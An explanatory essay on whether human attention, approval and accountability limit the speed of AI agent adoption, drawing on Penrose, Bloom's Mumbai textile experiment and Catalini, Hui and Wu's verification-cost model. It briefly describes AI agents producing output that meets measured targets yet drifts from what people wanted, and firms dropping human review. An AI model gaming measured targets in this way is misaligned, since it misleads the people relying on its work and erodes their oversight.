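# Human Managerial Attention and Approval as a Limit on the Speed of AI Adoption

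## What the argument claims

Managerial attention is the time people have to direct work, judge it and make decisions about it. Some economists and technologists argue that a shortage of it will limit how fast AI systems take over tasks in the economy, because a company can copy an AI system in minutes but not the people who supervise it. Others think the shortage matters only as long as people insist on supervising. The question became practical when companies began to run large numbers of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages.

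At a hypothetical insurance company, a claims manager oversees AI agents that investigate claims and draft fifty decisions a day. She needs about forty-five minutes to judge each one properly, so she gets through ten a day. By Friday evening, the agents have drafted 250 decisions, she has judged fifty, and 200 claimants are waiting for her to review theirs. If the company doubled the number of agents, the backlog would grow to 450 and no claimant would hear back sooner.

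The manager can ease this limit by reading less carefully, asking for a second manager, letting another AI system do part of the judging, or getting permission to send small decisions out unread. Much of the dispute is about how much these remedies help.

The manager is fictional, but *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes days with more than fifty agent threads open and gradual tiredness after some months of this work. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents at the AI company Anthropic spend most of a working session waiting for a person.

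Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AI labour can expand quickly.
2. Its output counts only once a person has directed it, approved it and agreed to answer for it.
3. The supply of that human input grows slowly.
4. So AI adoption can go no faster than the human input allows.

The claim about AI labour is the least contentious. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google with a million AI software engineers, each as skilled as its best human ones. The large cost of training such a system is paid once, and each copy then costs only the computing power it runs on. The scenario concerns AI that can do basically anything a person can, and Patel gives the whole of it a 25% chance of being roughly right. Some of this multiplication has already happened. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026)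 reports six hours of agent work at the company for every hour an employee worked.

The word "counts" can refer to what an organisation is able to use. An insurer cannot pay out on a draft that nobody will take responsibility for, and *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a paper on accountability among firms that use agents, argues that agents often make work easier to assemble without making it equally easier to defend. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a stronger claim in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). They argue that output can meet every measured target and still miss what people wanted unless someone verifies it, which here means finding out whether it is what was wanted. They treat unverified output of this kind as counterfeit value. If they are right, a company that gets permission to drop human approval,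 and does so, will only produce more work of unknown worth.

ChatGPT's rapid early spread is consistent with the argument because each new user reads the answers personally, so the supply of human attention grew with the number of users. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, a figure that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites in the case for rapid adoption. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short bursts of code, all of which a person can check in seconds. Human attention becomes a limit when checking takes an hour, or when one person has thirty agents.

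Human input grows slowly because biology fixes the time a person needs to check a piece of work, according to a summary of Catalini's research by MIT Sloan (2026), the business school where he works. One company can get around this for a while by hiring, but a whole economy can draw only on its own workers, who can move from doing work to judging it as AI takes over. That move could be large, but it happens only once. If one worker in ten supervises now and all ten end up supervising, the supply of supervisors rises tenfold and can rise no further.

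The argument's conclusion relies on a rule from factory management. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, takes the rule from Eliyahu Goldratt's Theory of Constraints. The rule is that speeding up one stage of a production line does not increase the line's output unless that stage was limiting it. Writing code faster therefore does not help if the people who approve the code cannot handle any more of it.

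The conclusion follows from the rule only if each piece of work keeps needing roughly the same amount of human time. The four steps don't state that assumption, and it is probably the weakest point in the argument. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites data that give reason to doubt it. Faros AI, a company that analyses software teams, tracked more than 10,000 developers and found that teams with high AI adoption took 91% longer to review pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague checks before they are added to the shared program. The same teams merged 98% more pull requests. If approval had been a hard limit, the number of merged changes could not have nearly doubled. Either the reviewers had spare time to begin with, or they found ways to spend less time on each change.

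### Four scarce things

"Human input" covers four separate things, and the reasons for expecting each to grow slowly are different.

Attention is scarce because the claims manager has only so many hours in a day, and she judges less well when she is tired. Better tools might let her judge twenty drafts instead of ten by reducing the time each one needs, but they would not give her more hours.

Sign-off authority is the recognised right to approve an action so that it can go ahead. It belongs to a position, and the number of people who hold it changes only when somebody changes the rules. For example, a bank sets lending limits by rank, and a hospital decides who may authorise a drug. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which proposes a framework for handing tasks to agents, suggests that critical and hard-to-reverse tasks may need several tiers of approval. More of this work would then require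 more approvals from people who are already busy.

People have limited attention, but they can still sign off on more work because a signature takes a second. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer about doubled. The median reviewer still commented on roughly three pull requests a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers can read code carefully and approve it without comment, but the most likely explanation is that they had more pull requests to approve and no more attention to give them.

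Trust, meaning confidence based on a system's observed successes and failures, also limits the speed of adoption because a track record takes time to build. If a wrongly refused claim leads to a lawsuit eighteen months later, nobody can know this month how good the agents' refusals are. Running a thousand agents instead of fifty produces more refusals but doesn't make the lawsuits arrive any sooner. Catalini and colleagues list this delay in feedback, along with the limits of human cognition, among the reasons checking stays expensive. Unlike attention, trust accumulates. A manager who has watched a system do well for three years can reasonably stop reading every draft, which frees hours for other work.

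Accountability means being the person or body that must explain a decision and bear the penalty if it was wrong. It is usually thought to be scarce because an AI agent has no licence, savings or liberty to lose, so a person or company must take the blame, and a sensible person will agree to answer for only so much that they have not seen. This is partly true, but chief executives already answer for millions of decisions they never hear about, and insurers sell protection against other people's mistakes. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sell the capacity to absorb losses when agents fail, and they call that capacity the new bottleneck. If it depends on money, however, it could grow about as fast as investors are willing to fund it, which is much faster than the number of experienced managers can grow.

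Unlike hours and elapsed time, which are facts of nature, sign-off authority and accountability depend on rules that people can change, so a limit based on them will last only as long as those rules stay in place.

### Delay, slower growth and a ceiling

Economists call an input a fixed factor when its supply grows very slowly or not at all while the other inputs grow. Farmland is the textbook example. A farmer who sends twice as many labourers onto the same field does not get twice the wheat, because each further labourer adds less than the one before. The fixed factor matters more as the other inputs improve. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who is broadly optimistic about AI, says in remarks that appear in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) that the stronger AI gets, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you". He lists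 energy, regulation, data and institutional sluggishness among these factors, so managers' time would be one fixed factor among several.

A fixed factor can delay growth in output or cap it. After a delay, output eventually reaches the level it would have reached without the delay. A cap is a limit that output, or its growth rate, can never exceed. Suppose an economy produces 100 units this year and AI would double its output every year if nothing limited it.

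| Year | No limit | Two-year delay | Growth held to 50% a year | Ceiling at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 225 | 400 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 338 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 400 | 506 | 400 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 1,600 | 1,139 | 400 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 25,600 | 5,767 | 400 |

The slower growth rate and the ceiling are both caps, but only the ceiling prevents the economy from ever reaching 102,400 units. With growth held to 50% a year, the economy reaches that size in a little over seventeen years instead of ten.

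In year 4 the delayed economy and the one under the ceiling both produce 400 units, so an observer with only that year's figures could not tell them apart. In year 2 the delayed economy looks the worst, while the ceiling has not yet made any difference. The speed of adoption today is therefore only weak evidence for or against a ceiling.

Much of the writing about slow AI adoption is about when AI's effects will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a "slow diffusion" camp that expects regulatory approval, liability worries, organisational change and infrastructure to hold adoption back however capable the systems are. It also includes the reply that electricity took decades to show up in productivity figures but still transformed the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects of AI to unfold over decades.

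Catalini and colleagues write that the value people actually get from AI stays "strictly capped" by society's capacity to verify. But they also think better monitoring tools and faster training of experts can enlarge that capacity, so the limit they describe is closer to slower growth than to a ceiling. A strict ceiling would require a human input that never grew and work that never came to need less of it.

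### Whose choice it is

Critics of the argument often say the limit holds only while humans choose to keep it. "Humans" might mean a firm, a profession or a state, which make that choice at different speeds and for different reasons.

A firm can quickly decide to require less human review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Developers did not have to reverse their changes at a higher rate, though He and colleagues say that this measure misses many kinds of defect. Some firms have eliminated human review entirely. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents, which forbid human review of code.

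Programmers have no licensing body that could object. Some of them insist online that humans "own the merge button", but that is only a custom, which an employer can overrule. Much of the work of auditors, doctors and structural engineers, however, has no standing without a licensed person's signature, and a hospital or building firm cannot waive that requirement to save money. Changing it means persuading the profession, whose members earn their living partly because the signature has to be theirs.

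A state can bind both firms and professions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that governance frameworks already direct users of high-risk AI to keep meaningful control and make the final decision. They add that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable. A legislature can require a person to sign, but it has much less power to make that person read. Laws also take years to pass or repeal, so a limit that lasts "only while humans choose" might disappear from a software company within months and still be in force in a hospital twenty years later.

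Writers on this question hold roughly one of three positions. The first is that the limit will last, because however capable AI becomes, useful output cannot exceed what people can check and answer for. The second is that the limit will last only until people drop it, because AI can direct and approve work in addition to doing it. In the book discussed in MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, Paul Cheek argues that companies that keep people in decisions AI makes more efficiently will lose ground to their competitors. The third position, held by Mitchell and colleagues among others, is that people should keep the limit on purpose, and that developers should put as much effort into what human overseers need as into what agents can do.

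Someone can hold more than one of these claims at once, for example by expecting firms to drop human approval and thinking they will be wrong to do it. Catalini and colleagues come close to this position. They expect individual firms to profit from using unverified agents, so they want liability rules that make firms bear the cost when those agents fail.

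## Why managers' time limits how fast firms grow

Economists treated attention as a scarce resource long before anyone had AI agents to supervise. In a 1971 essay on designing organisations that have plenty of information, the economist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Simon reasoned that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it (passage reproduced in Deeshaa's *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention*, 2015). When information is abundant, people therefore have to choose what to attend to.

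A tool that makes information easier to produce may therefore leave its users with less time than before. If an AI agent condenses forty pages of medical records into a one-page summary the claims manager can rely on, it saves her an hour, but if it drafts five more decisions, she has to read those too.

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose gave a reason why a company short of attention can't simply hire more people, something Simon's later point does not explain. Her book is the closest thing to a precursor of the argument about AI.

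### Penrose's argument

Penrose wanted to know whether something in the nature of any firm limits how fast it can grow. *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959)* (Mahoney, 2009) lists interviews with managers, long company visits and business histories among the sources of Penrose's ideas.

Penrose began with the point that somebody has to plan a new factory or product line and fit it in with what the firm already does. *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* (2007) quotes her view that managers with experience inside the firm must "at least know and approve" its plans and operations, even if they leave much of the detail to others.

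A firm cannot hire managers from outside who already know how it works. Even a talented outsider doesn't know which supplier always delivers late or whose estimates are usually far too low, and can only find out by working there. Some of this experience belongs more to the group than to any one person, because managers learn to work as a team by working together.

New managers have to learn from existing managers, who also have a business to run. Penrose counted even the time it takes to greet a new manager. The number of new managers a firm can absorb in a year therefore depends on how much time its experienced managers can spare. If the firm takes on more than that, its efficiency suffers.

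Suppose a firm has ten experienced managers. Running the existing business takes eight years of managers' time per year, which leaves two to spare. Each newcomer needs one year of an experienced manager's time, perhaps spread over several people, and is fully experienced by the end of it. The firm can take on two newcomers, so its management grows by 20%. In general:

growth rate = share of managers' time to spare ÷ years of their time each newcomer needs

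If the firm hires six people at once, teaching them takes six of the ten manager-years. That leaves four for running the existing business, which needs eight, so half of that work goes undone.

The following year there are twelve experienced managers. They run a business 20% larger and again have a fifth of their time free, so they can train 2.4 newcomers (the 0.4 is someone who starts late in the year). After ten years the firm has about sixty-two managers and can still grow by 20% a year. In Penrose's argument, managers' time limits how fast the firm grows but not how large it can become. Her firm is therefore like the economy in the earlier comparison whose growth is capped at 50% a year.

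The limit keeps rising because newcomers gain experience and can teach others, and because the managers who planned the last expansion have time again once it is running. Mahoney describes this freed time as an encouragement to grow, since a firm whose capable managers have spare time will look for something for them to do. Kor and Mahoney (2004) therefore treat top managerial and technical talent as the bottleneck on a firm's growth in a particular period.

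This claim is stronger than saying that experienced people are scarce across the economy. Even if the labour market had an unlimited supply of excellent managers, Penrose's firm could take on only two this year.

### What it costs to grow faster

The Japanese economist Hirofumi Uzawa turned Penrose's argument into a formula in papers of 1968 and 1969, and set it out again in a paper on public infrastructure, *Optimum Investment in Social Overhead Capital* (Uzawa, 1975). Let K be a firm's productive capacity, g the rate at which it grows this year, and I what the firm spends on growing. Uzawa wrote

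I / K = φ(g)

and called φ the Penrose function. It slopes upwards, since faster growth costs more, and it gets steeper, so each further percentage point of growth costs more than the one before. Okuno-Fujiwara and Shell (2008), in *An Interview with Hirofumi Uzawa*, describe the extra expense as the organisational cost of adding capital or otherwise changing how a firm does business.

Uzawa did not specify a particular curve, but φ(g) = g + 5g² can serve as an example for a firm with a capacity of 100. The g term is the price of the new capacity itself, and the 5g² term is the cost of disruption.

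| Growth this year | Capacity added | Total cost | Cost per unit added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 10 | 15 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 20 | 40 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 40 | 120 | 3.00 |

Doubling the growth rate from 10% to 20% multiplies the total cost by about 2.7. Much of the increase comes from growing faster, not just from adding more capacity. A firm that starts with a capacity of 100 and grows by 10% two years in a row reaches 121 and pays 31.5, while a firm that makes the same jump in one year pays about 43. The cost per unit added depends only on the growth rate, so a firm with a capacity of 1,000 that grows by 10% also pays 1.50 for each unit it adds.

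Under this formula, how fast a firm grows depends on what growth is worth to it. The last unit of capacity added costs 1 + 10g. If a unit is worth 2 to the firm, it pays to expand at 10% a year, and if AI raised that value to 3, the firm would expand at 20%. Uzawa's own model gives the same general result, that firms build up capital faster when it is more productive. Managers' time can therefore slow growth without capping it, and firms that gain enough from growing faster will pay the higher cost.

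The curve also doesn't show why fast growth is expensive. Slow builders or late deliveries of machinery would produce the same shape, so it doesn't establish that managers are the reason. Researchers have seldom tested Penrose's claim directly. *How does top management team composition matter for continual growth?* (2018) calls it a relatively less investigated part of her theory. The better evidence comes from related research on what happens when owners cannot or will not hand decisions to other people.

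### Seventeen textile firms near Mumbai

In 2008 Nicholas Bloom, an economist at Stanford University, and his co-authors began an experiment on 28 plants belonging to 17 textile firms near Mumbai. They published the first results in 2013. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment and a return visit nine years after the experiment began. The firms wove cotton cloth and averaged about 270 employees. Each firm's directors all came from one family.

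A consulting firm spent a month in each plant, diagnosing its problems and recommending changes from a list of 38 standard management practices. Plants that Bloom and his co-authors had picked at random then got four more months of help making the changes, while the others got only the diagnosis. The plants that got this help increased their use of the practices by 38 percentage points, compared with 12 for the rest. Output in the helped plants rose 9.4% relative to the other firms and productivity rose 16.6%, and Bloom and his co-authors estimate that the changes roughly doubled profits.

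As Simon would have expected, the plants made little use of the information they had before the intervention. In the treated group, 93% already recorded quality defects, often on paper, but only 29% monitored them daily or by type of defect, and none had a standard system for analysing the records and acting on them.

Bloom and Patnaik (2018), in *Management practices and productivity in India*, explain why well-run firms did not grow and take business from the others, even though better management paid so well. Owners did not trust anyone outside the family with decisions, so a firm stopped growing at the size that close male relatives could manage. The number of male relatives explained more than three times as much of the variation in firm size as management practices did. When the researchers returned in 2017, one of the 17 firms was closing after more than thirty years. Its owner had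 died without a close male relative to take over, and his widow was selling the business to someone who would build housing on the site.

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, 2011) attributes owners' distrust of outside managers to overloaded courts. An owner had very little hope of prosecuting a manager for fraud, so letting an outsider make decisions was dangerous. Firms could carry on this way because competition was weak; Chinese imports, for example, faced 50% tariffs.

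The finding about relatives needs more caution than the finding about consultants, because Bloom and his co-authors could assign consultants at random but not brothers. A prosperous firm may also be better at keeping brothers in the business. Still, the owners' explanation fits the pattern, and it adds something Penrose did not emphasise. In her account, an outsider becomes an insider after enough time in the firm, but non-relatives in these firms apparently never did, however long they stayed, because they lacked the owner's trust.

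Better records and gradually built trust also seem to help. Ideas for India's *Making good management stick* (2010) reports that owners delegated more decisions to middle managers after these records made it easier to see what was going on. Many directors were sceptical of the consultants at first, so the consultants often began with the easiest changes in one part of a factory, and moved on to harder ones after the directors had seen the results.

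The return visit shows how much of this depended on particular people. The treated plants' management score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.25 to 0.60 during the experiment but had slipped to 0.46 by 2017. In those plants, a change of plant manager accounted for more than half of the practices dropped. Across all the plants, directors having less time to manage them accounted for another sizeable part. Some of the practices most likely to be dropped needed a manager's attention every day, such as daily meetings about quality defects, although firms continued the daily checks that kept their looms running. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that, with only 17 firms, some of these differences could be due to chance.

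### India and the United States

Akcigit, Alp and Peters (2021), in *Lack of Selection and Limits to Delegation*, estimate that reluctance to delegate accounts for 11% of the difference in income per person between India and the United States.

They get there with a model in which the owner's time is the fixed factor. An owner has an amount of time T and spreads it evenly over n products, so each gets T/n. The profit on a product rises with the managerial time it receives, raised to a power σ that is less than one. Total profit is then proportional to

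n × (T/n)^σ = T^σ × n^(1−σ)

which grows more slowly than the number of products. If σ were one half, a firm that went from one product to four would only double its profit. Small firms barely notice this, because the owner can keep an eye on everything.

The owner can also hire outside managers. If she hires an amount m of managerial skill for a product, that product's managerial input rises from T/n to T/n + αm, where α measures how useful outside managers are to the firm. When α is zero, the owner's span of control (how much she can supervise) always limits the firm. When α is higher, the firm starts hiring managers once it reaches a certain size. From then on, each new product adds as much profit as the last, so the owner's fixed time no longer limits the firm's growth.

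Akcigit and colleagues distinguish α from managers' talent, which they count in m. The same manager may be less effective in a country where firms monitor staff badly or have poor information technology, or where weak contracts and low trust force owners to spend their own time watching the people they hired. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that a given manager is half as effective in an Indian firm as in an American one.

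Raising India's α to the American level would make the average Indian firm only about 4% larger, while lowering America's to the Indian level would shrink the average American firm by about 14%. The effects differ because many Indian firms are small for other reasons and would have little use for outside managers even if they could trust them. Indian firms with the potential to grow are the exception, and when they hold back, weaker competitors stay in business. Penrose similarly thought that small firms often survived because bigger ones "have not got around to mopping them up".

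These figures come from a model fitted to data, so they are less secure than the results of the Mumbai experiment. They also depend on that experiment, because Akcigit and colleagues used its estimated effect on output to work out how much managerial input is worth. The model assumes that hired managers can do everything the owner does, only less effectively, which is why delegation removes the limit completely. If some decisions had to stay with the owner, her time would start to matter again once the firm grew larger.

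### When the new managers are copies

If an insurer wanted to open claims departments in twenty new cities and put an AI agent in charge of each, Penrose would expect its experienced managers to limit how fast it could expand. Whether she would be right depends on which of her premises are true of copies of one trained model.

Her premise that a firm cannot hire people who already know it still holds for the first copy of an AI agent. The model's training may cover insurance law better than anyone at the company knows it, but it doesn't cover details such as the Leeds office's habit of exaggerating its backlog every December. The agent can read some of this information in documents, but somebody has to spend time getting the rest from employees.

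However, managers have to teach a model the company's ways only once if the company keeps what the model has learned in a form that other copies can use. If the teaching takes a year of an experienced manager's time, that works out to a twentieth of a year per copy for twenty copies and about two working hours per copy for a thousand. The time each newcomer needs in the formula for Penrose's growth rate then falls almost to zero. Human newcomers can't share their training like this, so this part of her argument applies to them but not to copies. The departing plant managers near Mumbai also seem to have taken their knowledge with them. Copies are less likely to do that, though a developer can withdraw or replace the model.

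The effect of AI agents on teamwork is harder to judge. Copies of one model have the same habits, so they probably need little time to learn to work together. They may also share blind spots that a team of people from different backgrounds would be more likely to notice. They still have to work with the company's human staff, who need time to learn how the agents behave.

Penrose's premise that experienced managers must at least know about and approve what the firm is doing applies whether the newcomers are people or AI agents. Twenty new departments give those managers more to know about and approve, even if the new department heads needed no training. The premise stops being true only if the company lets agents approve things or run the whole firm.

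Before people hand over those decisions, they have to learn which ones an agent can make. The Mumbai directors had excellent consultants with a proven list of practices, but still wanted to see the changes work in one part of a factory. The consultants could have advised a hundred factories without making any one director more confident. Similarly, copying an agent multiplies the work it can do, but each person who decides what to entrust to it still has to be convinced individually, unless they are willing to rely on someone else's experience.

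Owners would have different reasons to distrust AI agents. An agent has no relatives who could sell stolen cloth, so the owners' fear of ordinary fraud may not carry over. But an owner cannot take an agent to court, and has to seek compensation from the developer or an insurer. Better records should help, as they did in Mumbai. Agents can log everything they do, far more thoroughly than a weaving plant can with paper sheets, but if nobody has time to read the logs, the owner is no better informed than the plant owners were before the consultants came.

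Penrose's firm can keep growing by 20% a year because its new hires become experienced managers. Copies change her conclusion most because they may not do the same. If agents never gain the authority to approve anything, adding them does not increase the number of people who can. Take the firm with ten managers and two manager-years to spare, and suppose each agent needs a fiftieth of a manager's year, every year, for direction and approval. The firm can add a hundred agents in an afternoon, but then no more until it trains more people or each agent needs less of their time. Its growth is a sudden jump up to a limit, rather than the slow but endless growth Penrose described.

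## The case that human checking will limit an AI economy

Catalini, Hui and Wu's paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes the most developed argument that human checking will limit what people get out of AI. It extends the argument about managers' limited time from a single firm to a whole economy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect people to determine how fast AI is adopted, but they reason from how earlier technologies spread.

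### What it costs to do a task and to check it

Catalini and colleagues give every kind of task two costs. One is the cost of having an AI agent do it:

cost to automate = difficulty ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

Difficulty is how much someone would have to measure to find the right answer. Knowledge includes published science and companies' private records. Since computing power and knowledge multiply each other, doubling both cuts the cost to a quarter.

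The other is the cost of having a person verify the result:

cost to verify = checker's wage × feedback latency ÷ checker's experience

Feedback latency is the time it takes to find out whether a piece of work succeeded. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Experience lowers the cost of verification because an expert can often tell how something will turn out without waiting. The formula for that cost doesn't include computing power, so adding more makes work cheaper to do without making it cheaper to verify.

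This example uses invented numbers to compare two tasks at the insurance company. The first is calculating the payout on an accepted claim, where the accounting system catches a mistake within half an hour by comparing the payment with the policy. The second is refusing a claim, where a mistake may be discovered only in a lawsuit eighteen months (about 3,000 working hours) later. The checker earns $60 an hour and has 4 units of experience. Computing power and knowledge both start at 10.

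| | Calculating a payout | Refusing a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cost to automate | $1 | $10 |
| Cost to automate with ten times the computing power | $0.10 | $1 |
| Feedback latency | 0.5 hours | 3,000 hours |
| Cost to verify | $7.50 | $45,000 |

A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay to be sure the work is right. With a budget of $50, the firm would automate both the payout and the refusal but could afford to verify only the payout. More computing power increases the incentive to automate the refusal, but verifying it still costs $45,000.

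That figure looks odd, because the claims manager needed only forty-five minutes to judge a draft, which costs $45 at this wage. Catalini and colleagues explain that it covers the whole period when the checker is answerable for an undiscovered mistake. That liability is a real cost, but the formula treats it as if the manager did nothing else for eighteen months, whereas an insurer can be answerable for thousands of refusals at once. If one refusal in a hundred led to a loss of $20,000, the average cost would be $200 per refusal, which is still over budget but far below $45,000. Slow feedback does make verification more expensive, but probably by much less than the formula implies.

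Some direct evidence shows that checking can cost more than producing. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how hard AI-written misinformation is to check, compares the cost of generating an article with the cost of having an AI agent fact-check it. Articles from the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about 1.4 cents to generate and 17.9 cents to check, or thirteen times as much. For some of the cheapest models, the ratio was above a hundred. But machines did both jobs, so the gap can't be due to human biology. Most of the checking cost was for web searches, which a company could buy more of if it trusted the results.

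The effort people spend on checking isn't fixed either. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that a scientist sets out an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Presenting the argument more clearly therefore saves each of those readers effort. An agent that attached the relevant policy clause and evidence to each refusal might similarly cut the manager's forty-five minutes to ten.

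The two costs sort tasks into four zones. The names below come from Catalini and colleagues, and the examples are from the insurance business.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: calculating payouts | Runaway Risk Zone: refusing claims |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a storm-damaged roof | Pure Tacit Zone: keeping a regulator's trust over many years |

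As computing power grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Those in the right-hand column enter the Runaway Risk Zone, where agents can do the work but checking its quality is too expensive.

### Who will train the next checkers

Verification could also become more expensive over time. In the model, people gain experience by working and lose it gradually if they stop, so it settles at

experience = (time on routine work + time in simulated practice) ÷ rate of fading

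A checker who spends 40% of her time on routine work and loses 10% of her experience a year ends up with the 4 units of experience in the example. On a $50 budget, she can verify any task whose outcome becomes clear within three hours and twenty minutes. If agents take over most of the routine work and leave her spending 10% of her time on it, her experience falls to 1 unit. Verifying a payout then costs $30 instead of $7.50, and the $50 budget covers only tasks whose outcome becomes clear within fifty minutes.

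Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop, because beginners lose the work that would have made them experts. They cite the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The declines were concentrated in jobs where AI mostly replaced people's work. This is evidence that entry-level jobs are disappearing, but it is too early to know whether people who miss out on them will be worse at checking AI's work.

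Experts can make the shortage of checkers worse. When they correct an agent, they create training data that helps the next agent work without them. They can also charge more as they become scarcer. If a checker with twice the experience works twice as fast but costs three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more.

The paper proposes simulated practice as a remedy. In the example, the checker would regain her 4 units by spending 30% of her time on it. *Theory Slop*, a critical blog post drafted with AI assistance, questions whether simulations can replace junior jobs, which also teach people a profession's norms and expose them to accountability. The fuller version of Catalini and colleagues' model allows for imperfect simulations, but the core version counts an hour of practice as equal to an hour of real work.

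### Which assumption creates the ceiling

Whether the model supports the claim that verification caps the value of AI depends on how it combines people and agents.

They define the verifiable share as the fraction of all kinds of task that fall in the Safe Industrial Zone. If the insurer has a hundred kinds of task and sixty are in that zone, the share is 60%, and 1,000 agents count as 600. People can do the same work, so their hours are added on:

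measurable capacity = human time on measurable work + verifiable share × number of agents

Measurable work is work whose quality someone can capture in numbers. Only people can supply the rest, which includes directing agents and catching problems that no standard test would find:

non-measurable capacity = experience × time spent directing and verifying

The model then combines the two, using a number α between 0 and 1:

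effective labour = (non-measurable capacity)^(1−α) × (measurable capacity)^α

If α is one half, non-measurable capacity stays fixed at 100, and people no longer do any measurable work, effective labour is ten times the square root of the number of verified agents. The table shows how effective labour grows under three assumptions about the verifiable share.

| Agents | Share stays at 60% | Share falls by a quarter with each doubling of agents | Verified agents stay at 600 |
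|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 245 | 245 | 245 |
| 4,000 | 490 | 367 | 245 |
| 16,000 | 980 | 551 | 245 |
| 64,000 | 1,960 | 827 | 245 |

With a steady share, effective labour doubles whenever the number of agents quadruples, and it can keep doubling without anyone working more hours. In this case, human checking slows growth but does not stop it. In the next column, the share falls towards zero, but effective labour still has no ceiling because the number of agents rises faster than the share falls. Effective labour has a ceiling only in the last column, where people can verify a fixed total amount of work, so the share falls in inverse proportion to the number of agents.

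That assumption may well be true. The claims manager gets through ten drafts a day however many agents she has. But the assumption isn't part of the formula for the verifiable share, which counts kinds of task and ignores how much work there is of each kind. If verifying one payout is affordable, payouts count as verifiable however many there are.

Catalini and colleagues state the missing step without deriving it from their equations. They write that the volume of agents' activity will outstrip human oversight, "forcing the verifiable share to zero", but a share that falls to zero slowly wouldn't produce a ceiling. A fuller model might add this step by letting wages change. As agents multiplied, companies would compete for checkers and bid up their pay until fewer tasks were worth verifying. The paper discusses rising wages for experts, but its core model holds them fixed.

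*NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery by AI, states the assumption explicitly. If a system has to verify every candidate discovery, and verifying takes far more effort than generating, then verification limits how fast it can make discoveries. If it verifies only the most promising candidates, the limit depends on how well it can identify them. An insurer that could reliably tell which fifty of its thousand drafts were doubtful would face a much looser limit than one that had to read them all.

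Whether human checking creates a ceiling also depends on the formula for effective labour. Catalini and colleagues describe verification as a weak link, so that even if AI did 99% of the work, the last 1% of human oversight would hold everything back. But their formula lets plenty of one input make up for a shortage of the other, a choice they explain in a footnote as a manageable baseline. A formula that allowed less substitution could produce a ceiling even with a steady verifiable share, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows for research.

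In the model, the harm done by unverified agents also limits the value of AI. Suppose the share stays at 60% and a tenth of the unverified agents' work drifts from what people wanted. Each additional agent then wastes 0.04 units on average. If effective labour is the economy's output, output minus waste peaks at 375 units with about 9,400 agents. With 37,500 agents, waste equals output. However, this limit comes from using agents on tasks nobody can verify. An insurer could avoid it by letting agents calculate payouts but not decide whether to refuse claims.

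### What happens to work nobody checks

Catalini and colleagues don't expect companies to be so careful. They call the arrangement in which people check agents' work "dynamically unstable" and write that the bottleneck "does not stop deployment". The less a company has to pay when its agents fail, the less it will spend on verifying their work. Their paper makes the best-known case for a limit on AI's value, but it predicts that adoption will continue past that limit.

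Programmers already seem to release AI-written code without fully reviewing it. MIT Sloan reports that AI systems produce more code than people can review line by line, and that often "the code ships anyway". *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) treats a shortage of checking as a problem of hidden quality. If AI-generated certificates make fraudulent goods look authentic, fraudulent and authentic goods sell at the same price, and buyers get worse goods, though not necessarily fewer.

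Professions with strict liability may be less likely to let unverified work through. *Theory Slop* objects that lawyers, doctors and engineers already sign off on work under licences they could lose, so failing to check it would ruin their careers. Catalini and colleagues partly agree, since they expect companies in healthcare, finance and defence to keep paying for expert checkers. Their prediction is therefore strongest where harm takes years to appear or falls on people who can't easily sue.

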